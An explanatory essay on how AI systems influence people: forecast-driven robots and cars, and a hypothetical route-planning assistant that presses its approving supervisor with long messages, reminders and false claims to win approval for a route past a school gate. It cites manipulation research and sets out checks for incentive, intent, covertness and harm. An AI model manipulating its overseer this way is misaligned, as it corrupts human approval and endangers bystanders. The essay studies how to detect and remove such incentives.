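An unconditional forecast can also be dangerous because it assumes that people ignore the robot. A planner using one will not predict when the robot's approach is likely to make a pedestrian step off the kerb. Designers could use a conditional forecast to check whether a plan might endanger someone, and an unconditional one to calculate how much the robot gains from the plan. The robot would then stop if its approach might drive someone into the road, but driving them into a doorway would not increase its calculated gain.

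Some influence remains even without an incentive. Everitt and colleagues point out that their test doesn't cover side effects. A robot that takes the left side of a passage because the floor is smoother still makes people walk on the right. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommendation service, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Their objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some change.

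Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive makes a machine safe only if its unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They call this condition stability and admit it is hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many directions. A pedestrian's position in a narrow passage is much less stable, because almost anything a robot does there will change it.

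Updating the forecast can also bring back some of the incentive. In the car example, drivers respond to the one-metre cut by braking enough to restore half a metre. If engineers retrain the forecast on those drivers, it includes half a metre of braking, and the car cuts in by 1.5 metres. Drivers then restore 0.75 metres, and the next version cuts in by 1.75. With repeated retraining the cut approaches two metres, although no version of the car received credit for making a driver brake.

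A planner that looks ahead may have an incentive to influence people even without retraining. In the table experiment, the unconditional forecast ignored the robot's plan but used the last second of both arms' movements. A planner using this forecast could work out that reaching for a bottle now will change the forecast a moment later. Engineers therefore have to check whether the robot's actions can affect future forecasts as well as the current one.

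### An assistant that needs approval

Systems can also influence people through on-screen text. Suppose a software assistant plans routes for a company's delivery robots, and a supervisor must approve each new route. Approval works like a joint constraint, because the assistant can satisfy it by improving the route or by changing the supervisor's mind.

The assistant's best route saves 10 minutes per delivery but passes a school gate at closing time. A revised route avoids the school and saves 7 minutes. If the assistant is scored on the time it saves on approved routes, its choice could look like this:

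| Route and message | Minutes saved | Chance of approval | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| School route, plain account | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Revised route, plain account | 7 | 90% | 6.3 |
| School route, pressing | 10 | 75% | 7.5 |

When the assistant can only inform, it revises the route. But if it can use long messages, repeated reminders and warnings about impatient customers to raise the chance of approval by 15 percentage points, it keeps the school route. The revised route would score at most 7 even if the supervisor were certain to approve it.

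AI systems can already be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The systems changed people's attitudes by about 14 percentage points, 6 points more than elite debaters did. In another experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

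Much of the systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. People largely could not tell which claims were false, and felt they had learned as much from those as from true ones. A supervisor may therefore feel well informed after reading false claims.

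The participants were paid volunteers, mostly discussing political issues, so a supervisor who knows the streets and is responsible for the robots might be harder to persuade. A change in attitude also differs from a change in the chance of approval. The effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would be too late for a supervisor who had approved the route the same afternoon.

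The company could limit the length and frequency of the assistant's messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to human levels, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only about as persuasive as elite debaters with extra coaching. That is still very persuasive, so a limit would reduce the pressure without removing it.

### Four ways to examine its influence

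*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by software in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not combine these into a single definition, because each is hard to measure and philosophers disagree about which are necessary. The four are useful to the supervisor's company as separate checks.

To check whether the assistant has an incentive to influence its supervisor, the company can draw a diagram and look for a path from the assistant's message through the supervisor's opinion to the assistant's score. Such a path exists if approval earns points. Carroll and colleagues say that a language model trained to win human approval probably has an incentive to get it by any available means, including a tone of authority that hides mistakes. The incentive may grow if the assistant plans over months, because it could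 gradually get the supervisor used to approving quickly. The check can miss pressure that the assistant has copied from manipulative writing in its training data.

The company could remove the incentive by scoring each route on the chance that the supervisor would approve it after a plain account. The school route then scores 6.0 however hard the assistant presses the supervisor, so the assistant revises it. But the assistant also has no reason to inform the supervisor, because its message no longer affects its score. The company would have to reward good information separately, for example by asking the supervisor afterwards whether the route passes a school and giving the assistant credit if the supervisor answers correctly.

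**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it produces that effect by reasoning or planning towards an objective. They add that this does not excuse the designers. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves, for its own formal definition, that a system can intend an outcome only if there is a path from its decision through that outcome to its score. Such a path is not enough to establish intent, because a badly trained system may never discover what it could gain.

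One proposed test changes how the system's actions affect the world and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. The company could tell the assistant that a fixed checklist will decide approval and that nobody will read its message. If the assistant stops pressing, it was probably pressing to get approval. The result is harder to interpret than that of a similar test on a car's planner, because an engineer can read the planner's forecasts and score directly, while a language model's expectations are difficult to extract.

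The company would need to test separately whether the assistant makes false promises, such as that the robots will slow down near the school, and whether it misreports facts, such as how many children use the gate. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading language models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings and found that a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055. Instructions and binding incentives mattered most when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent a fact.

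**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring it by testing how well people understand the system. For example, the company could ask the supervisor to predict which facts the assistant will leave out. Asking the supervisor directly about influence may be unreliable, because people can be wrong about what influenced them, and a question about pressure may prompt them to say that they felt some.

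Carroll and colleagues also argue that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This definition of coercion is too broad. A supervisor who approves the route to stop the reminders knows what is happening and resents it, but could easily have refused. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, which fits better. The reminders would be coercive if, say, the assistant could get the supervisor dismissed for refusing.

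**Harm.** Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The company could give a second supervisor a plain account of the same route and compare the two decisions. If pressing often changes the decision, the next step is to find out whether anyone is worse off as a result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly measures separately how often a model uses manipulative methods and how much those methods change what people believe and do. An assistant that presses constantly but never succeeds also needs correcting, because it may succeed with a more tired supervisor.

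Approval may harm people other than the supervisor. A quick approval can save the supervisor time and please their employer, while children leaving school have to walk round a line of robots. A company that measures only the effect on the supervisor would miss this harm.
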